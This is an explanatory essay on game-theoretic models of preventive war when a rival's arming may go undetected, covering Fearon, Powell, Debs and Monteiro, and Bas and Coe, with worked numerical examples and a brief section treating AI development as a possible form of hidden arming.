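# Hidden arming and preventive war: when a rival's investment in power cannot be seen

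## Power shifts, bargaining and hidden arming

A preventive war is an attack that a state launches to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It can be an invasion, a single air strike or an act of sabotage. Political scientists analyse such wars with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their standard models treat the rival's growth in power as something that simply happens, the way an economy grows. But many of the cases that worry governments involve a deliberate decision, such as starting a nuclear weapons programme, which states usually try to keep secret.

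Hidden arming is investment in future power that a rival may fail to observe before it takes effect. A state that fears hidden arming can err by waiting while its rival arms, or by attacking a rival that is not arming, as the United States and its allies did in Iraq in 2003. The second error is a mistaken preventive war.

### The bargaining range

War destroys lives and wealth on every side. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two states that know this do not avoid these losses by agreeing beforehand on roughly the settlement that the war would produce.

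Two states, A and B, must divide a prize worth 1, such as a piece of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the war costs each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.5 to A (0.6 − 0.1) and 0.3 to B (0.4 − 0.1). A prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting, and this interval is called the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning and cA and cB are the two sides' costs, the range runs from p − cA to p + cB. Its width is the sum of the costs, here 0.2, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The cost terms also reflect how much each side wants the prize, so a state with little to gain from victory has high costs in this sense even if few of its soldiers would die.

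The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that the leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. Fearon thought indivisible prizes were rare, since states can add money or trade one issue against another. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that indivisibility would not matter even where it exists. The two states could draw lots for the whole territory, with a 0.6 chance for A and 0.4 for B, and each would have the same odds as in a war but avoid its costs. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw can still refuse to hand the territory over.

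### Private information and the motive to mislead

Fearon found two explanations of war between rational states that this argument does not rule out. One is that a state may know something its rival does not. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B's cost of war is 0.1 and a 60% chance that it is 0.3. If A demands 0.7, B accepts in either case. If A demands 0.9, B accepts if its cost is high and fights if its cost is low. The larger demand is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 to A, which is more than 0.7. A therefore demands 0.9 and runs a 40% risk of a war that neither side wants.

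A cannot rely on asking B how much war would harm it, because whatever the truth, B would say the harm was small in order to face the smaller demand. Fearon proves that in this kind of game, announcements with no direct consequences for B change neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as A does not pick its demands at random. B can make its claim believable by doing something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but such steps also create a danger of war.

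His main example of hidden strength is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. He based this estimate on good intelligence and on knowledge of a reformed and little-tested army. Japan could not bring the two sides' estimates together by talking, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

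Baliga and Sjöström (2024) argue in *Causes of War*, their survey of the formal literature, that uncertainty about strength is a greater obstacle to peace than uncertainty about costs. If the two sides are unsure only about each other's costs, a mediator can propose a division in proportion to military strength (0.6 to A, 0.4 to B), and both will accept it whatever their costs. If they are unsure about strength, no procedure can guarantee peace once the uncertainty is large compared with the costs of war. In the running example, suppose A's chance of winning averages 0.6, but each side's private strength can shift it by up to 0.3, so that the true figure lies between 0.3 and 0.9. If the combined costs are 0.2 and every level of strength is equally likely, war breaks out at least one time in six however the two sides negotiate.

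Powell doubts that missing information is the underlying cause of many wars. In the standard informational models, states that knew everything about each other would never fight. His counterexample is the British government of 1939, which became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims, because it realized that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy.

### When everyone can see the shift coming

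Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it. This can happen even when neither side has secrets.

Suppose A and B now divide a prize worth 1 every year, and each values a share received next year at 0.9 of the same share received this year. The winner of a war receives all future prizes, but the damage takes 0.1 from each side in every year that follows. A would win a war with probability 0.6 this year and 0.9 from next year on, and both states know this.

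If B attacks now, it can expect 0.3 a year, worth 3.0 in total today. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. From next year A could secure 0.8 a year by fighting (0.9 minus 0.1) and will not settle for less, so B can then get at most 0.2 a year, worth 1.8 today. B attacks because waiting is worth at most 2.8.

Both states would do better than war if A took 0.6 every year and B took 0.4. A would get 6.0 in total instead of the 5.0 it expects from war, and B would get 4.0 instead of 3.0. A would gladly promise this split, but next year it will be able to demand 0.8, and there is no court or police force above states to hold it to the earlier terms. B knows this, so it cannot rely on the promise.

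Powell gives the general condition. Write V for the total value of all the prizes, MA and MB for what each side can secure by force now, MA′ for what A can secure by force next year, and δ for the discount factor, which is 0.9 in the example. Bargaining breaks down when

δMA′ − MA > V − (MA + MB).

The left side measures the shift in power. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each state gets as much as it could win by fighting. In the example the shift is 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 and the surplus is 10 − 8 = 2, so war follows. A very patient B would attack if A's chance of winning were about to rise by more than 0.2, the two states' combined yearly loss from war. At a discount factor of 0.9, the rise would have to exceed about 0.28. The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If A's chance rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in steps of 0.05 a year, the two states could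 find an acceptable bargain every year.

In Fearon's original version, a smaller shift in power is enough to cause war. Both sides suffer the war's damage only once, the winner enjoys its gains for ever, and the rising state makes all the demands. If A's chance of winning rises from p1 to p2, B attacks when δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)², where cB is B's loss from the war. With cB = 0.1 and the same discount factor, B attacks once A's future chance exceeds about 0.67, a rise of only 0.07. The size of the shift needed to cause war therefore depends a good deal on whether the war's damage lasts, which is the modeller's assumption rather than a finding.

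In both versions, B attacks because it fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept" once A is strong, not because it expects an invasion. B need not think A greedy or be unsure of its motives. Fearon uses the example of 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia had reason to promise restraint in the Balkans, where its interests conflicted with those of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, but a stronger Russia would have been able to press its claims there despite any promise. Fearon does not say that this alone caused the war. The Germans seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, and in his reading the fear of Russian growth made them more willing to gamble.

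Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, objects that the conditions in Fearon's theory are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon partly agrees, conceding that anarchy and private information are always present and so cannot by themselves explain why there is war in one year and peace in another. The models can still show which quantities, such as the size of the power shift or the cost of fighting, make war more likely.

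### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

Baliga and Sjöström distinguish pre-emptive war from preventive war, two terms that people often use interchangeably, by what the attacker fears. A state launches a pre-emptive war because it expects an imminent attack and wants to strike first. It launches a preventive war because it fears a long-term change in the balance of power, even if its target has no plan to attack anyone.

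Pre-emption requires an advantage in striking first. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks and 0.5 if it waits for B to attack. If each side also loses 0.1 by fighting, A needs a share of at least 0.65 to keep it from striking, and B needs at least 0.4. The two shares add up to 1.05, more than there is to divide, so no peaceful division is safe from a surprise attack. Fearon doubts that this often happens in so pure a form. Even the European leaders of July 1914, who apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, had been at peace with the same weapons until then. Powell sees the same mechanism in pre-emptive and preventive war, since a side that holds back lets the advantage pass to its opponent, which is also a large and sudden shift in power. But a pre-emptive attacker thinks in days and looks for signs of mobilisation, while a preventive attacker tries to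 judge what its rival will be able to do years later, which is much harder to observe.

### If the growth is a choice, why does the threat not stop it?

So far A's power has grown by itself. But Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in relative power result from military investments. These are called endogenous power shifts because they follow from a party's own decision.

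This ought to make preventive war very rare. Let A be the target, which may be arming, and B the deterrer, which decides whether to attack first. A can start work on a weapon that will raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9 in a year's time. B sees the work begin and attacks, for the reasons in the last example. A then gets its war payoff of 0.5 a year and has paid for a weapon it never got to use. If it hadn't started the weapon, it could have kept a share between 0.5 and 0.7. A sensible A therefore doesn't start, and B has no reason to attack. Fearon had already noticed that a rising state can gain by limiting its own new strength. He saw this in the old diplomatic custom of "compensation", in which a state that won territory let its rivals make matching gains so that they had less reason to attack it.

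Yet states do start secret weapons programmes, and other states have gone to war over programmes that turned out not to exist. Neither should happen if growth in power is a choice and the threat of attack makes that choice unprofitable. Debs and Monteiro argue that both happen because arming may go undetected.

In that case, the two mechanisms that Fearon treated separately operate together. A cannot commit to not exploiting any new power it gains, and it may also be unable to show that it is not gaining any. Fearon left the combination of preventive motives and private information for later research.

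Game theorists distinguish a hidden type, where one side does not know what sort of actor it faces, from a hidden action, where it does not know what the other side has done. A side's type includes how much it wants the prize and how well its army fights. The Japanese army's quality in 1904 was a hidden type, because it was already fixed by the time of the bargaining and the Russians had misjudged it. Secret arming is a hidden action, so B may understand A's aims perfectly and still not know whether the laboratory is at work. Baliga and Sjöström note that unobserved arming decisions can cause war even when each side knows the other's type.

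B can start with a rough probability that A is a certain type and revise it as evidence comes in. To judge whether A has taken a hidden action such as arming, B has to work out whether A would gain from it, which depends on what A expects B to do. If A is confident that B will not attack, A gains by arming. If A is sure that B will attack regardless, arming wastes money, so A stays unarmed and B attacks an unarmed country. B's suspicion and A's incentive to arm therefore have to be worked out together.

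### AI development as a form of arming

The same reasoning can apply to artificial intelligence if an AI system is a source of power and its development is hard to see. A developer produces a model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's many internal numbers until it performs well. The largest runs take weeks or months. Compute means the chips, and the running time on them, needed to train and run models. Developers keep most of these chips in data centres, which supply the electricity and cooling to run them in very large numbers. An internal model is one that a developer has trained and uses itself but has not released. These would look different to a spy, because a data centre is a large building that draws a lot of electricity, a training run is activity on the chips inside it, and an internal model is a set of files.

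AI capability might count as future power because a sufficiently able system could help its owner find weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks, design weapons, or speed up research, including research on the next system. As with a weapons programme, the spending comes first and the advantage arrives when the system works. Whether the advantage would be large and sudden enough to matter is disputed. Under Powell's condition, a lead in AI would have to shift what the two sides could win by force, and that shift would have to be larger than their losses from fighting. Open war between two nuclear powers would be enormously destructive, so the expected shift would have to be enormous too. Sabotage of a data centre might do far less damage to both sides, and if it stayed limited, a much smaller shift would be enough to make it tempting.

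## The basic model: arming that may go undetected

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the target decides whether to increase its power. They set out to analyse secret weapons programmes, which are clearly a choice. In other cases, economic growth and deliberate arming can sometimes be hard to separate, since a government can speed up industrialisation and an army may expand simply because the economy has grown.

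### Who moves, and what the deterrer sees

The simplest version of the model has two periods. In the first, the target decides whether to pay a cost k for a new military capability, which will not be ready until the second. Before then, the deterrer looks for signs of the programme. If the target is arming, the deterrer finds clear evidence with probability p; if it is not, the deterrer finds nothing. (In the bargaining examples above, p was a chance of winning a war, but from here on it is the probability of detection.)

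The deterrer then either attacks, which stops the programme, or offers the target a share of the prize. The target can accept the offer or fight. If the deterrer does not attack, the new capability arrives in the second period and the two sides bargain again, with the target in a stronger position.

In this model, the deterrer may detect a programme that exists, but it never sees evidence of one that doesn't. Finding nothing doesn't prove that the target is unarmed, because a programme may be well hidden. A mistaken preventive war therefore occurs only when the deterrer attacks without having detected a programme.

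Besides k, the results depend on the effect of arming, E, and the cost of preventive war, C. Write wT(0) and wD(0) for what the target and the deterrer would each get from a war fought with existing weapons, wT(1) for what the target would get from a war fought with the new ones, and δ for the discount factor. Then

E = δ[wT(1) − wT(0)] and C = 1 − wT(0) − wD(0).

E is the extra share the target can extract once it is stronger, and C is the part of the prize that fighting destroys.

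Suppose the target would get 0.3 from war today and the deterrer 0.6, so war destroys 0.1 of a prize worth 1. The deterrer makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so in peacetime it gives the target the 0.3 the target could get by fighting and keeps 0.7. With the new weapon, the target could get 0.8 from war. If the second period counts as much as the first, E is 0.5 and C is 0.1. Arming costs 0.05.

Under these bargaining rules, the deterrer gets 0.7 in peace and 0.6 in war, while the target gets 0.3 either way. The deterrer therefore bears the whole cost of fighting, and an unarmed target has no reason to mind being attacked. This indifference is plainly unrealistic, and it affects how hard secret arming is to deter.

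### When the threat of attack is enough

If E is smaller than k, the new weapon is not worth its price and the target does not arm. If E is smaller than C, the deterrer prefers facing a stronger rival to fighting a preventive war. The target then arms if doing so is still profitable, the deterrer does not attack, and peace holds although the balance of power changes. Powell's condition likewise compares the size of the shift with the losses from war.

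The threat of attack matters when E exceeds both costs, as it does in the example. Suppose the target believes that the deterrer will attack if it finds clear evidence and otherwise stay peaceful. Arming then costs k for certain and brings E only if the deterrer misses it. The target stays unarmed if

(1 − p)E ≤ k.

With perfect detection the left side is zero, so even a very cheap weapon isn't worth starting to build. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* presents this as a limit on how far commitment problems can cause war. The target still cannot promise to use new strength gently, but it doesn't try to acquire any.

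The condition can hold without perfect detection. With E at 0.5 and k at 0.05, it holds once p reaches 0.9. The rival then does not arm, so the deterrer does not attack and can safely assume that if it detects no arming, there was none.

### When it is not enough

Suppose p is only 0.6. If the deterrer attacked only on clear evidence, the target could expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from an investment of 0.05, so it would arm. If the deterrer always attacked, the target would stay unarmed and the attacks would serve no purpose. Neither side can settle on a fixed plan, because the other side's best reply would give it a reason to change.

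In the only stable outcome, neither side can be sure what the other will do. The target arms with probability q, and the deterrer, if it detects no arming, stays peaceful with probability r. Each side is willing to randomize only if its two options are equally good for it.

Take the deterrer. An attack costs it C. Waiting costs it E if the target has in fact armed without being noticed. The chance of that, given that the deterrer has found nothing, is q(1 − p)/(1 − qp): the probability that the target armed and escaped detection, divided by the probability of finding nothing at all. The deterrer is indifferent when this chance multiplied by E equals C, and solving for q gives

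q = 1/[p + (1 − p)E/C].

The target pays k to arm. It gains E only if the deterrer misses the programme and then also decides not to attack, which happens with probability (1 − p)r. The target is indifferent when (1 − p)rE equals k, so

r = k/[(1 − p)E].

In the example, q is about 0.38 and r is 0.25. In 1,000 such confrontations, the target arms in about 385. The deterrer detects 231 of these programmes and attacks. In the other 769 cases it finds nothing, although 154 of the targets have armed and 615 have not. It cannot tell the two groups apart, so it attacks three quarters of each, or 115 armed targets and 462 unarmed ones. Of the 808 wars that result, 462, or 57 percent, are mistaken.

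When this deterrer finds nothing, it knows there is an 80 percent chance that the target has no programme. It is still willing to attack, because an undetected programme would harm it five times as much as a war. It is indifferent between attacking and not attacking when the chance of a programme is C/E, here one in five, and this threshold does not depend on how good its intelligence is.

### What it means for a government to randomise

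A mixed strategy is a plan to choose between actions with set probabilities. A natural objection is that governments don't decide at random whether to build a bomb. It is also unclear why a government that doesn't care which option it picks would use exactly the probabilities that keep its rival guessing.

Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, proposed a rationale for mixed strategies that meets both objections. Applied to secret arming, it starts from small differences between governments that their rivals cannot see. Suppose the cost of arming is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.049 and 0.051, depending on, say, how strongly the finance minister objects, and only the target knows the exact figure. With p at 0.6, a target arms only if its cost is below about 0.0498. Each target makes a definite decision based on its cost, but the deterrer faces a rival that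 arms about 38 percent of the time. In the same way, small hidden differences in the cost of war lead some deterrers to attack and others to hold back. Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem* explains that almost every mixed-strategy equilibrium is the limit of such definite decisions as the hidden differences shrink to zero.

This answers the complaint about dice, but it does not show that governments would arrive at these probabilities. A tax office can learn how many people cheat because it deals with thousands of them. A government worried about a secret weapons programme may face only a few such cases in a generation, and it may not find out how many of the targets it left alone were arming. The model requires each side to estimate correctly what the other is likely to do, but it doesn't explain how they would learn to do so.

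### Better detection

The next table keeps E, C and k as they are and changes only the detection probability.

| Detection probability p | Target arms | Deterrer attacks after finding nothing | War | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| 0.6 | 38% | 75% | 81% | 57% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 50% | 72% | 31% |
| 0.89 | 69% | 9% | 65% | 4% |
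| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | none |

The size of these figures depends on the values chosen, so they are not forecasts. If arming cost 0.08 instead of 0.05, for instance, the chance of war at p = 0.6 would be 69 percent instead of 81. But Debs and Monteiro prove the direction of the changes in their appendix. As detection improves, war becomes possible under fewer conditions. Where it remains possible, it becomes less likely, and a smaller share of the wars are mistaken.

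The chance of war falls from 90 percent to 65 as p rises from 0 to 0.89, then drops to zero at 0.90. Just below this threshold, the deterrer attacks almost no one without evidence, but about 70 percent of targets still arm and it catches roughly nine in ten of them. At the threshold, arming is no longer worth the risk, so all targets stop at once and the wars that followed detection disappear. This sudden drop depends on all targets having almost the same costs and gains. If the cost of arming varied widely between countries, those with the highest costs would stop first and the risk of war would fall gradually.

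Surprisingly, targets arm more often as detection improves, up to the threshold. They arm 38 percent of the time at p = 0.6 and 56 percent at p = 0.8. When detection is good, a deterrer that finds nothing is reassured and rarely attacks. Arming is therefore safer for a target that escapes notice, which offsets the greater risk of being caught. In equilibrium, targets arm just often enough that a deterrer that finds nothing will still consider attacking.

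Below the threshold, small improvements in detection make arming more likely. Debs and Monteiro prove in the appendix that wars and mistaken wars decline with better detection, but their formula for q increases with p, and so does the corresponding formula in the version with many periods. Their summary, that transparency deters power shifts and secrecy tempts states to present them as a fait accompli, is true only when comparing the two sides of the threshold, since nobody arms above it. An intelligence service that became somewhat better at finding secret programmes should, on this model, expect to find more of them, both because it would miss fewer and because there would be more to find.

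The deterrer gains nothing from improvements that stop short of the threshold. At p = 0.6, it loses an average of 0.081 to wars and another 0.019 to the few targets that succeed in arming. At p = 0.8, there are fewer wars but more rivals succeed in arming, and the figures are 0.072 and 0.028. The total is 0.1 in both cases, the same as it would lose by always attacking without looking. At p = 0.9, the loss drops to zero. By this reckoning, a government deciding how much to spend on surveillance would have little reason to pay for a modest improvement but strong reason to pay for one that crossed the threshold.

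The formula for q doesn't contain k, so below the detection threshold, making weapons more expensive doesn't change how often targets arm. If export controls raised the cost of arming from 0.05 to 0.08, targets at p = 0.6 would still arm 38 percent of the time. War would become less likely, however, because the deterrer could hold back more often without making secret arming attractive. The controls would also lower the detection threshold from 0.9 to 0.84, which would change the decision to arm only for targets with p between those two values.

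The same pattern appears in the inspection game, a standard model in which an inspector decides whether to check and a citizen decides whether to break a rule. In its classical solution, the crime rate depends neither on the size of the penalty nor on the gain from crime. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes this result as undermining the efficacy of deterrence policy. The parallel with secret arming is only partial, because the value of the weapon does affect how often targets arm. Whatever the target gains in later bargaining, the deterrer loses, so a more valuable weapon makes the deterrer more willing to attack on suspicion, and targets therefore build it less often.

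### Why patience may not bring peace

In the two-period game, the deterrer cannot reward restraint, because the target decides whether to arm before the deterrer makes an offer, and after the second period there is no future to bargain over. Repeated dealings often make cooperation possible, because each side would lose future benefits by cheating. If the game continued, two patient states might reach an understanding in which the target stays unarmed and the deterrer gives it a better share in return.

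Debs and Monteiro test this in a version with no final period. Each period follows the same sequence as before until the target acquires the new capability, which it then keeps permanently. A preventive war now removes the target's opportunity to arm for only N periods, where N measures the attack's effectiveness, and then the same problem returns. If either side breaks the understanding, both return to the suspicious play of the basic model, in which their decisions depend only on the current military situation, regardless of past good conduct.

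Patience makes the target harder to satisfy. The usual argument for cooperation assumes that cheating brings a quick gain and a lasting punishment. Here successful cheating brings a lasting gain, since the target enjoys its new strength in every later period, while the cost of the weapon is paid once. The more the target cares about the future, the more the deterrer has to offer to keep it unarmed. Let Δ be the increase in the target's share in each period once it has the weapon. For two very patient states, an understanding that keeps the peace without arming is possible only if

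(1 − p)Δ ≤ C/(N + 1).

The left side is the average gain per period a target could expect from secretly arming, and the deterrer's concession must be at least that large. The right side is the cost of a preventive war spread over the N + 1 periods between one attack and the next. If the concession exceeds that cost per period, the deterrer prefers to fight.

If Δ = 0.5, C = 0.1, p = 0.6 and an attack sets the target back by nine periods, the target would need an extra 0.2 in every period to refrain from arming. The deterrer would lose an average of only 0.01 per period by fighting every tenth period. The detection probability would have to be at least 0.98 for both sides to accept the understanding. Greater patience cannot close this gap, because the calculation already assumes that both sides are as patient as possible.

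The deterrer may also gain little by fighting. If an attack delays arming only briefly and the new weapon changes little, fighting repeated wars is worse for the deterrer than living with an armed rival. Unless the two sides can agree on concessions, the target then arms and the deterrer accepts it.

### Effective attacks and innocent targets

In the same version of the model, the more effective a preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a target that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro regard this as an explanation of why powerful states attack weaker ones on ambiguous evidence, as they argue the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

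A deterrer that can stop a programme for a long time needs less suspicion to justify an attack. Targets know this and arm less often, so an attack made without evidence is more likely to hit a target that has not armed. Lowering the cost of an attack has the same effect. In the two-period example with p = 0.6, if C falls from 0.1 to 0.05, targets arm 22 percent of the time instead of 38. The chance of war falls from 81 to 78 percent, but the share of wars that are mistaken rises from 57 to 75 percent.

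With many periods, the effectiveness of an attack also determines whether war can happen at all. Let Δ and C both be 0.1, k 0.05, p 0.6 and the discount factor 0.9. If an attack sets the target back by two periods, the deterrer does slightly better by making the concession needed to keep it unarmed than by fighting, and peace is possible. If the setback lasts three periods, the deterrer prefers to fight. War then breaks out with probability 0.870 in any period when the target could arm, and 88 percent of the wars are mistaken. With a setback of nine periods, the probability is 0.865 and 95 percent are mistaken.

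According to Debs and Monteiro's corollary, more effective preventive wars are less likely and more often mistaken. In this example, the drop in likelihood is tiny compared with the rise in the share that are mistaken. The corollary applies only where war is already possible, so it does not cover the move from two periods to three, which made attacks more effective and turned peace into an 87 percent chance of war. A longer setback also reduces the number of wars over time, because the deterrer has no reason to attack again until the target regains the ability to arm.

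### How much rests on the assumptions

In the two-period game, an attack always stops the programme. Suppose instead that one attack in five fails and the weapon arrives anyway. Even a target that is certain to be attacked can expect to gain 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 from arming, twice what it costs, so it will arm however good the deterrer's intelligence is. The deterrer will attack, since a four-in-five chance of avoiding a loss of 0.5 is worth 0.4 and war costs it 0.1. War is therefore certain even if both sides can see everything. In the example, transparency no longer guarantees peace once more than one attack in ten fails, and bombing a dispersed or deeply buried programme may well fail more often than that.

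Transparency fails so easily here partly because the target loses only k when an attempt to arm fails. The deterrer makes all the offers and leaves the target no better off in peace than in war, so an attack does not make the target worse off. Secret arming would be easier to deter if the target received a share of the gains from peace. With an equal split, the target would get 0.35 instead of 0.3 in every peaceful period and would lose the extra 0.05 if its arming provoked a war. In the original game, where attacks always succeed, a detection probability of about 0.82 would then be enough to deter it, compared with 0.9 before.

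The model also simplifies intelligence by leaving out false reports, which real agencies do receive. A deterrer that sometimes saw convincing evidence of a programme that did not exist would sometimes attack by mistake, which never happens in the model. Evidence that could be false would also deter arming less well, because a target that stayed unarmed would run some of the same risk of attack as one that armed.

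*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2023) distinguishes mistrust, which is doubt about a rival's type, from misperception, which is imperfect observation of its actions, and misunderstanding, which is doubt about what the rival has itself observed or how far it trusts you. Debs and Monteiro's model contains only misperception. In the two-period game, the target has to decide before the deterrer's spies report, so it makes no difference whether the target knows what they found. It matters a good deal when the two sides are trying to maintain a deal over many periods, because the deal has to specify what happens after each report. The version with many periods treats the reports as public. But intelligence agencies keep their reports secret, and a target that doesn't know what they contain may be unable to tell whether a smaller concession is a response to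 suspicion or a breach of the deal. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that when observations are private, a single misperception can start an extended period of conflict.

Mistrust also changes the results. The basic model assumes that the deterrer knows what the weapon is worth to the target and what it costs, and that no target is determined to arm regardless of the consequences. Suppose instead that some targets are, and the deterrer cannot tell which. At p = 0.6, it will attack every target on which it finds no evidence of arming if it believes that more than 38 percent of all targets are determined to arm, the same figure as q. An ordinary target then has no reason to arm, because the deterrer will attack it in any case. At p = 0.9, where the basic model has no wars, the deterrer would still attack the determined targets it caught arming, but it would attack without evidence only if it believed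 that more than 71 percent of all targets were determined to arm.

The model also simplifies by letting only one side arm. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, had already studied two states that both invest in military capacity before they bargain. Neither state starts with private information, but the paper shows that, across a large class of models, each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. Secrecy there helps both states bargain, whereas the target in Debs and Monteiro's model uses it to avoid being attacked before its weapon is ready. If each side were both target and deterrer, both motives could operate together, and neither side could remove the danger just by improving its own intelligence.

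The finding that better information makes war less likely depends on what is hidden. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa 2026) considers a state that does not know its own strength and can pay to find out in secret, for example through a military exercise. Its rival then makes it a single offer. If finding out is very expensive, the state never does so, and the two sides remain equally ignorant and at peace. If it is cheap, the state always finds out, and fights when it is stronger than the offer assumed. War is most likely when the cost is moderate, because the rival doesn't know whether the state is informed and may make an offer suited to the wrong case. Under some conditions secret knowledge prevents a war, since a state that learns it is weaker than it thought may accept terms it would otherwise have refused. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the target never finds that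 a weapon has added less strength than it expected, because it knows in advance exactly how much stronger it will become.

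## Other models: slow progress, inspections and uncertain power

In Debs and Monteiro's two-period game, a weapons programme succeeds in one step, the deterrer never receives a false report, and the target cannot prove that it is unarmed. Real programmes take years and often stall. Spies sometimes report weapons that don't exist, and governments can let inspectors in. Other models include these features, which changes several of the basic game's conclusions.

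### Programmes that advance by chance

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) study a nuclear programme with two stages. The target can invest in it each period. An investment completes the first stage with probability ε and the second with probability λ, after which the target has the bomb. The target can complete both stages in one period.

The deterrer must judge how far the programme has got. In each period it learns with probability σ which stage the programme is in, and otherwise learns nothing. If it finds a second-stage programme, it attacks at once. It would rather leave a first-stage programme alone, since war is costly and it can still attack later.

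Suspicion grows the longer there is no news. If ε and λ are both 0.1, the chance that the programme has reached the second stage is 9 percent after one period without news, 33 percent after five and 50 percent after ten. If the second stage is easier than the first, suspicion levels off at ε(1 − λ)/[λ(1 − ε)]. With λ at 0.3 and ε still at 0.1, it never passes 26 percent, because a target that had reached the second stage would probably have the bomb by now, and the model assumes that everyone would know.

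Bas and Coe prove that waiting becomes less attractive with each period without news, so the deterrer may eventually attack without evidence. If it learns that the programme is still in its first stage, waiting becomes as attractive as it was at the start. In a version with only one stage, the danger is the same in every period, so the deterrer attacks immediately or not at all.

The confrontation can end in three ways, depending on chance. The target may complete both stages before the deterrer finds out, which is surprise acquisition. The deterrer may discover a second-stage programme and attack it. Or the deterrer may run out of patience and attack on suspicion, perhaps while the programme is still in its first stage. Bas and Coe call this last outcome a mistaken war, but "premature attack" is a better name here because the target really is arming.

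The next table keeps ε and λ at 0.1 and supposes that the deterrer attacks after five periods without news.

| Chance of news in each period (σ) | Target gets the bomb | Attack on a discovered second-stage programme | Attack on suspicion, second stage | Premature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 12% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 41% | 14% | 29% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 80% | 2% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 89% | 0% | 0% |

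Better monitoring almost eliminates premature attacks but hardly changes how often war occurs, which stays between 85 and 89 percent. When monitoring is poor, improving it can make acquisition slightly more likely, because news that a programme is still in its first stage reassures the deterrer and gives the target more time, which can outweigh the greater risk of discovery. Better monitoring also generally makes the deterrer willing to wait longer, which helps the target further, but the table leaves this effect out.

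Slowing a programme down can backfire for a similar reason. Suppose the deterrer attacks after two silent periods, σ is 0.3, and ε and λ are again 0.1. The target gets the bomb 4 percent of the time. If sabotage halves both chances of progress and the deterrer still attacks after two silent periods, the figure falls to 1 percent. But a deterrer that believes it has more time will wait longer, and if it now waits five periods, the figure rises to nearly 6 percent. Bas and Coe find that changes in a programme's speed have the expected effect when they are too small to alter how long the deterrer waits. Large changes generally have the opposite effect, though Bas and Coe show this by simulation and do not prove it.

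In Bas and Coe's model, no realistic level of monitoring deters the target from investing. Investing is free and the deterrer offers nothing extra to a target that holds back, so the target invests whenever it can. Good detection works in Debs and Monteiro's game because arming there costs money. Assuming that investment is free is a strong simplification, though less so for a country that already has reactors and trained physicists than for one starting from nothing.

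The result also assumes that the two sides cannot make a deal. In separate work on non-proliferation agreements, Bas and Coe find that a deal is possible only if there would otherwise be a costly conflict. The two sides are most likely to reach one when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. The deterrer enforces an early deal by threatening sanctions and a late one by threatening immediate conflict. A late deal also has to be more generous to the target, so a target that expects one will refuse an early offer and keep working on its programme.

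### When the technology spreads to both sides

Bas and Coe's earlier model, in *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), leaves out the decision to arm. A new military technology reaches each of two states by chance, and neither can speed up or stop its arrival. Once one state has it, the other is at least as likely to get it as before, because it now knows the technology works and may be able to steal it.

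Whether the states fight then depends on what they expect, so a state may attack to prevent a shift that would never have happened, or wait and suffer one that does. In the first section's example of a yearly prize, B attacked because A's chance of victory was certain to rise from 0.6 to 0.9 the next year. If the rise instead has a fixed probability each year until it happens, then by the same arithmetic B attacks only if that probability is above about 78 percent. Below that, while A is still weak, it can give B enough of the prize to make waiting worthwhile.

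Bas and Coe find that when one side already has the technology, war is more likely if the shift in power is large, probable and durable. A lead that the other side will soon match is less worth fighting over. They use this finding to explain why President Truman did not attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had nuclear weapons. American leaders knew about the Soviet programme but expected it to take much longer than it did.

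War can also break out when neither side has the technology, if one side is more likely to get it first or if both expect a war once either has it. Fearon assumes that power shifts in one direction, so the declining state in his model fears only the peace that would follow the shift. If either side might gain the advantage, the prospect of a later war can itself be a reason to fight now.

### A target that can open its doors

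Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, return to a target that chooses in secret whether to build a bomb. Here, a target that has not built one can prove it by opening its facilities to full inspection, and the deterrer then leaves it alone. If the target refuses, the deterrer consults an intelligence system that reports "bomb" or "no bomb". The report is correct with probability α whether or not the target has a bomb, so the system can raise false alarms as well as miss bombs.

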